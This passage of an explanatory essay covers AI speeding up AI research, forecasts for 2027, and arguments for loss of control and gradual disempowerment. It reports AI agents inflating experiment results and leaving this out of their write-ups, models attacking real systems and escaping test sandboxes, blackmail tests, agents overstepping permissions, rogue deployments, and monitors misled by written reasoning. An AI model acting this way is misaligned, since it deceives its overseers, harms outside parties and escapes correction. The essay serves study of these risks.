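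The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper. However, scores from newer unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-off jump.

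METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would hurt the company commercially and help its competitors speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also removed the analysis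 of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop). The benchmark evidence by itself supports some acceleration, but readers have to trust METR's judgement that AI causes most of it and that no obvious bottleneck would prevent more.

There is some reason to trust METR over Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the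 models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much faster are the researchers?

A company must more than double its researchers' speed to make its models improve twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the difference between these two speedups in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

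AI capability depends on both software and training compute. If only software progress speeds up, its pace has to more than double to double the overall pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives growth rates of 4.5-fold a year for training compute and ninefold for software, which are about 2.2 and 3.2 doublings a year, or 5.3 in total. Raising the total to 10.7 without faster compute growth requires 8.5 software doublings a year, or 2.7 times the old rate. Cotra's own range for this software speedup is 2 to 3 times.

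Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter about equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as fast to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to keep the new pace. Cotra estimates that labour would have to be roughly 10 times as fast, with wide uncertainty. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company.

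Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal Slack polls in October, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. People voted with emoji and had no way to compare themselves with colleagues who lacked AI. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies a more than twofold speed-up from coding agents alone if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

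METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study compared the two models on one well-defined task, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

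The larger dispute is over how much of the speed-up comes from extra computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting these extra chips cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. METR's finding doesn't settle this because it concerns the chips used to train released models, not those used to test new ideas. However, Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders lack the internal figures that could confirm it. If he is right, Davidson has less reason to think that labour alone can drive progress without running short of chips, and limits on research computing power would slow the loop considerably.

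### A forecast for 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates when two milestones will arrive. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, roughly corresponds to superintelligence.

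All the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

Several kinds of evidence influenced the forecasters, and METR's assessment was the biggest single one. If progress is twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. It also puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of a rapid takeoff. They then used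 several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each additional ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
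| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because growth in those runs is slower than in a typical run that matches only the November figure.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they all rely on data from one company. Some of that data is its employees' own impressions, and the rest comes from an assessment whose main evidence is secret. Uncertainty in the data also makes the results uncertain. If AI's share is still 80%, a total speed-up of 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, means AI contributes only about 1.2, while a total of 3 means it contributes about 2.4. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn of possible modelling errors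 but doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

Still, people outside that group were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose models of research productivity both Cotra and Tadepalli draw on, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Davidson is less convinced than the AI Futures Project that acceleration will continue once AI does all the research, but he agrees that full automation now looks much closer.

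### Can AI do research without people?

METR's evidence so far is mainly about AI that helps human researchers, while the Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work entirely without them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the agents had never seen. In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to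 try next.

Neither came close to the human method's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. After the researchers corrected for the slowdown and excluded improvements outside the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People therefore have to check everything such agents report, which uses up much of the time the agents save. In the feedback loop,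 such errors could also end up in the next generation of models if unchecked.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, and both had probably seen the human researchers' paper during training. They still couldn't fully match its result, so coming up with the idea is not the only obstacle. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they note that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

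In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure. They gave agents two questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the projects rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that such tests are useful because most benchmarks cover narrow tasks with answers a computer can check, while AI research can be much messier.

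These results are compatible with METR's. An assistant that can implement any idea in an hour may speed up a good researcher enormously and still pick bad ideas when left alone. Epoch AI's results are evidence against extrapolating directly from today's speed-up to full automation, because the remaining work may be the hardest to automate. But one training technique and two case studies are a small sample, and there are already newer versions of the agents in Epoch AI's main test. If the newest models did well on a repeat of that test, using a paper they had not seen, that would be much stronger evidence for the 2027 forecast than another rise in benchmark scores.

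### Would slow adoption hold it back?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step, diffusion, usually takes decades. Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals, banks and governments will be cautious about adopting AI because mistakes there can do serious harm and someone is legally responsible for them. On this view, even a sudden jump in what AI can do would affect the economy gradually, giving people time to respond.

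AI companies are the first to use their own models, so the feedback loop doesn't depend on adoption by hospitals or banks. METR recorded the day each new model became available to most Anthropic employees, because a model can help build its successor before the public knows it exists. Old equipment, regulation and reluctant staff slow adoption elsewhere, but these barriers are much weaker in a company that makes AI and employs people who want to use it.

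The objection is stronger for the progress in other fields that would follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that progress would speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computer science. A superintelligence would still have to wait for clinical trials and construction work, so abundance could arrive long after the software that makes it possible.

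Slow institutions may not make the transition safer, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a world where technology advances ten times faster than people can deliberate to one where everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have been over in 31 hours, and Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in it, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Slow adoption gives people time only if dangerous capabilities also spread slowly. An AI that escapes its developer's control wouldn't need wide adoption to be dangerous, and neither would a small group that keeps the best system for itself.

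## How a fast takeoff could end in extinction or loss of control

An intelligence explosion would not by itself hurt anybody. It becomes dangerous if the resulting AI has goals that conflict with people's and people can't stop it. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
2. Most goals make resources, influence and continued operation useful.
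3. An AI far more capable than people could gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against everyone else combined.
4. People would then survive only if the AI had some reason to let them.

The first three premises lead to loss of control. Extinction also requires the fourth, and an AI that has no such reason.

### Two versions of the argument

*The Problem*, published in 2024 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the strongest version of this argument. MIRI has worked for two decades on alignment, the problem of directing AI at intended goals. It expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, whether the builder is a company, a democracy or a dictatorship.

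*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070, each assuming the ones before it: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands what it could do with power over people; (2) there will be strong incentives to build it; (3) versions that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) the power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

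Carlsmith's version gives people more chances to avoid disaster, such as deciding not to deploy a system or reacting to the first trillion dollars of damage. His version also doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff or a single dominant AI, because many systems could together disempower humanity. Someone who finds each of the six claims likely can still doubt the conclusion, because if each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, all six together have only a 26% chance. Carlsmith's own estimate in 2022 was above 10%, while MIRI's leaders put extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Carlsmith made his estimate before joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a move he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

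### Does training produce the intended goals?

Developers build a modern AI by choosing a learning algorithm, which adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well. They don't write its goals directly, and they often can't tell why the finished network makes a particular choice. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that a very capable system could safely pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system. It considers inner alignment more fundamental because training shapes behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour.

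Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI could likewise pick up goals that fit its training but no longer match its developers' intentions once it has new options. Carlsmith points out that people can deliberately steer much of AI development, whereas nobody steered human evolution, but he doubts that this settles whether their control will be good enough.

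Many people object that today's models mostly do what they are asked. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most of them "pretty well aligned" despite its title. MIRI replies that good behaviour proves little, because an AI with the wrong goals would also behave well until it had a real chance to take power. Testing it beforehand is like trying to find out whether someone would abuse political office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. But if good behaviour fits MIRI's theory as well as bad behaviour does, no ordinary test can count much against the theory.

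Bad behaviour by AI models is still informative, and there were many examples in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

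Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

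Other tests produced similar failures. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so configuration errors can't explain all of these failures.

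The incidents are strong evidence that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, but much weaker evidence that models have lasting goals of their own. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the model was still trying to solve its assigned exercise, and no model worked with other agents or hid what it had done. One model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, although it usually kept attacking when researchers reran the episode. This pattern is close to what Barak calls bounded misalignment.

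Can better training fix the problem? Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put an older Claude model into fictional dilemmas where it could get its way through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of additional training:

| Additional training data | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
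| Similar dilemmas in which an AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| A set of those explanations about three times as large | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1%, with 1/28 as much data as the larger set |

The last result is the most encouraging, because the model learned from conversations and then behaved better when it had to act. But training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A company that looked only at the test would have thought it had solved the problem.

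Less than three months after these findings came out, Anthropic disclosed what Mythos 5 had done. The company had trained one version of the model on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, rewarding it only for accepting failure. It released the other version, which its employees found more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, more training on such impossible tasks cut the average score for biased reasoning from 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. The released model scored 4.1.

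In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models' true rate may be lower, since they acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Still, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

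The first premise therefore holds for current methods. MIRI's stronger claim, that a superintelligence would very probably end up with goals its makers never wanted, goes well beyond this evidence. Training moves behaviour in the intended direction, sometimes further than researchers expected. Even if training produced an obedient AI, people could use it to seize power.

### Would most goals make power useful?

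The chess program Stockfish captures pieces because doing so helps it win, not because it hates its opponent. MIRI argues that an AI with almost any long-term goal would similarly do better if it kept running, kept the same goal and controlled more resources. People who might retrain it or switch it off would be obstacles. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

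An AI without long-term goals has less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. A system that only has to finish a report by noon has little use for political influence or for staying switched on after that. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources and continued operation can be useful means to an end. But they argue that whether a system seeks them depends on its objective and constraints, so a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. MIRI's answer is that companies want AI that can carry out long projects, and that no system can do so reliably unless it keeps pursuing its aim when plans go wrong.

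Mythos 5 offers a small example of power-seeking as a means to an end. During an exercise, it looked for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an account. Acquiring money was not part of the assigned exercise. But it pursued no goal beyond the exercise, and in some of the incidents models tried to stop their task, unlike the relentless agents MIRI describes.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers more cases and summarises the organisation's first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When tasks were hard, AI agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. So there is good evidence that AI will seek resources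 for a task, though so far little evidence that it will seek power for its own later use. The difference between these behaviours may shrink as tasks get longer, because an agent that runs a business for a year can use money and influence throughout.

### Could an AI gain a decisive advantage?

MIRI asks readers to imagine advanced AI as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people. In one week they would do almost 200 years' worth of thinking. MIRI expects such an AI to win a conflict with humans for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

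But such minds would still have to wait for experiments and construction, and a one-day experiment would feel like 27 years to them. MIRI accepts this but argues that good planning can replace many tests. Engineers who design space probes can't afford to launch one after another, so they plan carefully and run simulations. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to prefer very small machinery, which it could build and test quickly.

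The space-probe comparison works best where simulations are reliable. Engineers understand the physics of spaceflight very well, but in less familiar fields they need experiments to learn what to simulate. The time those experiments take makes a takeover within days of the first superintelligence much less plausible, but it doesn't protect people from an AI that can wait. MIRI expects a hostile system to hide its abilities and make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. How much the delay helps people then depends on whether they notice the system's preparations.

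Ability alone is also not enough for an AI to act independently on a large scale. Sienicki and Sienicki list four other things that help: freedom to choose its own steps, access to outside systems, the capacity to keep operating, and strategic competence. Without them, a system that excels at mathematics may have little influence beyond its users. People could restrict each of these, although companies have commercial reasons to grant autonomy and access.

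METR found that AI agents inside AI companies in early 2026 plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating adversaries than at engineering. These abilities are far from a decisive advantage, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

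METR was reassured partly because models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which let monitors read it. A METR researcher playing the part of a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

That safeguard has since weakened. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning can also mislead monitors. One Anthropic monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the repository incident because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged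 about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour, so oversight could still keep up with capability.

### Why speed matters

People usually make technology safe by learning from its failures. MIRI argues that this won't work with superintelligence, because no earlier test could reproduce the situation of the first system able to take over. If developers have misjudged that system, they may not get a second attempt. A slow takeoff would at least provide many intermediate systems, each a little more dangerous than the last, whose failures people could survive and study.

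Anthropic's investigation shows how long such study can take. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. By September, it still had no definitive explanation for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. A six-month takeoff could have started and finished in the time it took to find the January incident.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI can do and what people can understand, monitor and interrupt. The gap grows whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than people's means of control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can use the formula to calculate when the gap becomes dangerous. A growing gap may be harmless for a while if safeguards start with a large margin, but a fast takeoff would use up that margin quickly.

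Optimists reply that AI can also speed up safety research. *Alignment is not solved* argues that an automated alignment researcher as capable as a human is in sight, and that it could work out how to align superintelligence if people could. Claude already writes almost all the research code for the Anthropic work the paper describes, and it automatically searches models for misalignment. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI for such work. But an AI of roughly human ability is easier to check than a superintelligence, so its help could be valuable even if people don't fully trust it.

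Checking the agents' work also takes time. They may inflate their results, as they did in Epoch AI's tests, and an error in alignment research may be harder to detect than a bad benchmark score. How much researchers can check then depends on how long AI stays near human level. If that period lasts three years, they could use one generation of systems to study the next, and it would be much harder to predict whether a takeover would happen. If it lasts three months, they might have to trust work they had no time to verify.

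### From loss of control to extinction

MIRI gives three reasons why an AI that gained a decisive advantage might kill everyone. People depend on land, energy and materials that it could use for other things. People might also threaten it, for instance by building a rival superintelligence. Or, without intending to harm anyone, it might build machinery so quickly that the waste and heat made Earth uninhabitable within months.

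The winner of a conflict wouldn't necessarily exterminate the loser, since it might gain more from trade. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at every job can benefit from leaving some jobs to a weaker partner. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger side gains more by taking the weaker side's resources. For example, after the invention of the car, people replaced horses rather than continuing to trade with them, and slaughtered surplus horses to make glue.

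The horse example also supports a less extreme conclusion. Horses lost their economic role but did not die out, because some people care about them. An AI with even a slight concern for humans might likewise spare them, since feeding and housing everyone would take only a small part of what a planet-wide industry could produce. But an AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to give up even that small part. The fourth premise therefore depends on the first, and specifically on how badly training would have to miss its target for the AI to end up with no concern for people at all.

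Killing everyone is also harder than defeating them. Sienicki and Sienicki separate human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but can never regain influence. Evidence that AI could cause one of these is not evidence that it could cause the others. An account of extinction has to explain how each of the following barriers would fail:

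| Barrier | Why it might save people | What an extinction story has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | People may notice the danger and stop it before it spreads | Why they notice too late or cannot act |
| Geography | People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees | What reaches every surviving group |
| Adaptation | Survivors can change how they live and don't need all of modern civilisation | Why no way of living remains possible |

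A global breakdown of infrastructure, for example, could kill enormous numbers of people without killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki write the risk from such disasters as p(1 − Q), where p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q is the chance that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes. As an illustration, if p were 10% and Q were 90%, the risk would be 1%. Preparing for survival and recovery therefore matters even if prevention fails, because it can raise Q. The formula leaves out gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any catastrophe.

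Geography and adaptation protect people best against a disaster that eventually ends. They would be less useful against an AI that kept looking for survivors or kept changing the environment. MIRI's scenario of runaway construction would defeat both protections, but it requires industrial power on a planetary scale. An AI would need far less to take control of governments or computer networks, so loss of control could come well before extinction became possible.

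People might then live for a long time under an AI that they could not remove, as in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario. Carlsmith objects to humans losing power to systems that nobody chose to put in charge, though he does not assume that humans should always keep it. People's survival would also be insecure, because it would depend on the AI continuing to leave them the resources they need, even as its power grew.

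## How people could lose influence without any takeover

People could also lose control of their future even if every AI system does what its users ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a degree of consent. As AI takes over what people contribute, those who run these institutions have less reason to care what people want. Human influence over the economy, culture and the state could then shrink until nobody can restore it.

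*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that societies wage wars and pollute, but points out that they have also made people richer, longer-lived and far more numerous. People keep institutions roughly on their side by voting, choosing what to buy, and doing work that nobody else can do. Even a dictator who ruins the population loses tax revenue and recruits.

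AI directly weakens the second kind of influence. It may also remove a restraint inside institutions, because an AI system that follows directions more ruthlessly than employees do would push a company or ministry harder towards its existing targets, including the bad ones.

### The economy

Most people live on wages, and their spending gives firms a reason to produce what people want. If AI does the work, wages fall, and firms earn more by selling to whoever has the money, such as governments and companies building more data centres. People could also lose their current role in making business decisions.

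Suppose AI can do a certain task as well as a person. An employer then won't pay a person more than the AI costs, so AI's cost caps the wage. If an hour's worth of the work costs $40 when AI does it, and this cost halves every year, the cap after t years is 40/2ᵗ dollars:

| Years from now | Highest hourly wage | Yearly pay for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | $80,000 |
| 1 | $20 | $40,000 |
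| 2 | $10 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $5 | $10,000 |

Suppose a company's workers earn $30 an hour, or $60,000 a year, and AI that can replace them costs $40 an hour. If they all went on strike today, replacing them would cost the employer an extra $20,000 a year for each worker, so the employer would rather give them a raise of up to that amount. After five months, AI also costs $30 an hour. A strike would then cost the employer nothing, so the workers lose their bargaining power before their pay falls. Those who won't work for less than $15 an hour lose their jobs after about 17 months, when the price of AI falls to that level.

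The cap on wages applies only where AI does the whole task as well as a person and customers don't mind AI doing it. Wages could rise for work that AI can't do, or that people prefer to get from another person. Falling prices might also let $5 buy more, though perhaps not more land or electricity, which data centres need too. If demand for AI exceeds the supply of chips, the price of AI could stay well above the cost of running it.

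### Culture

Ideas, customs and stories spread when people adopt them and pass them on. A custom that leaves its followers unable to work or raise children tends to disappear along with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, praises its point that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint goes away once AI makes human labour obsolete.

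AI can already write, make recommendations and keep people company. Media companies could use it to make increasingly addictive content, and 80,000 Hours expects that the same techniques could influence politics. AI may also become part of people's close relationships. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. He adds that there is no conclusive evidence yet on whether such bonds replace human ones in the long term.

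This is the most speculative part of the argument. Propaganda and self-destructive fads spread long before AI, so the need for human participation was never a strong safeguard against harmful ideas. AI could still make the problem worse if AI systems write most of what people read and increasingly decide what gets passed on.

### The state

Citizens have leverage over rulers because rulers need revenue, officials and soldiers, and need to avoid strikes and revolts. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their citizens, and often give them less say as a result. AI could put many more governments in that position. Taxes on AI companies could replace income tax, software could replace officials, and drones and automated surveillance could replace soldiers and police. A small group could exploit this to seize power, but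 citizens would lose leverage even if nobody tried.

Elections might continue while the winners controlled less and less. Officials may not understand the AI systems behind public services well enough to change them safely. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that people could become unable to follow finance, politics or science, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

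When people lose influence over the economy, their influence over politics and culture becomes harder to defend, and the reverse is also true. If AI replaced most of a country's office workers, unions would lose members and money, while AI companies would pay a growing share of taxes. The government would then have more reason to listen to the companies than to the unions. The companies could also pay for more persuasive media, which would make voters less likely to demand limits on automation. With fewer limits, AI would replace more workers.

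### Why a dividend might not be enough

A state could make up for low wages by taxing AI and sharing out the money. In the example above, a full-time worker earns at most $10,000 a year after three years, and a state dividend of $50,000 would bring the total back to $60,000. If the state taxes wages at 20%, it used to collect $12,000 a year from this worker. Now it collects $2,000 and pays out $50,000, so the worker has the same income but costs the state a net $48,000 a year instead of providing revenue.

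Kulveit and colleagues argue that such payments shift the burden onto the state. People who have lost their economic power now depend on their political power to keep the money coming, just when the state needs them less. They can no longer put pressure on anyone by refusing to work, and the state would save money if they left the country.

People would still have the vote, and that could be enough to protect their interests. In many countries, pensioners live largely on state payments and are still a powerful group of voters. But their governments also need the working population, and a government that needed hardly anybody would be new. Gradual disempowerment could also weaken democracy itself, and Barak's case against a permanent underclass depends on democracy. People might be more secure if they owned shares in AI companies, because a government can cut a payment more easily than it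 can confiscate property, though they would still need courts to enforce their rights.

### Why nobody has to intend it

80,000 Hours describes how people might begin to lose influence. A financial firm uses AI to trade better than its rivals, and a politician uses AI advisers to win elections. Neither feels disempowered, and their competitors copy them because they succeed. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The board could still take back control in principle, but few boards would accept such a loss.

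Firms may keep automating even if all of them would be better off stopping. If a company with 1% of the economy's payroll and 1% of its sales replaces its staff, it saves all their wages but loses only about 1% of what those workers used to spend, and other firms lose the rest. Each firm therefore gains by automating, although together they may eliminate much of the demand for their products. This is a coordination failure like the race between AI developers, and a firm can't escape it by being careful on its own.

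Rising living standards could hide the loss for years, giving people little reason to complain as their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a more extreme stage, "absolute disempowerment". Jedlička notes that they compare people at this stage to "cattle in an industrial farm". In the most extreme case, people could go extinct if the economy stops providing what they need to live.

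### Other accounts of slow failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly argued that AI would make it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure, so society would get better at hitting targets that only approximate what people care about. Police might bring down the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. Over time, people would find it harder to notice or correct the difference. In the second half of the essay, some AI systems also learn to seek influence for themselves, and a crisis may reveal that people can no longer control them. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that even if AI pursued perfect targets, the people who set them might no longer need anyone else.

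*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, concentrates on people outside the elite. Its title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their populations. Drago and Laine argue that once AI produces most wealth, powerful actors will gain more by investing in AI than in people's education or health. They think an elite may remain firmly in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the elite could also eventually lose control because of competition.

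Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. These problems might be manageable separately, but each makes the others harder to handle.

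Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in breakdown, but gradual disempowerment might not involve one, because factories, banks and ministries could run better than ever while people lost their say in them. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Better cybersecurity and backup systems would make an accumulative collapse less likely, but they would do little for citizens whose government no longer depends on them, and at worst would protect the systems those citizens could no longer influence.

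### How far has it gone?

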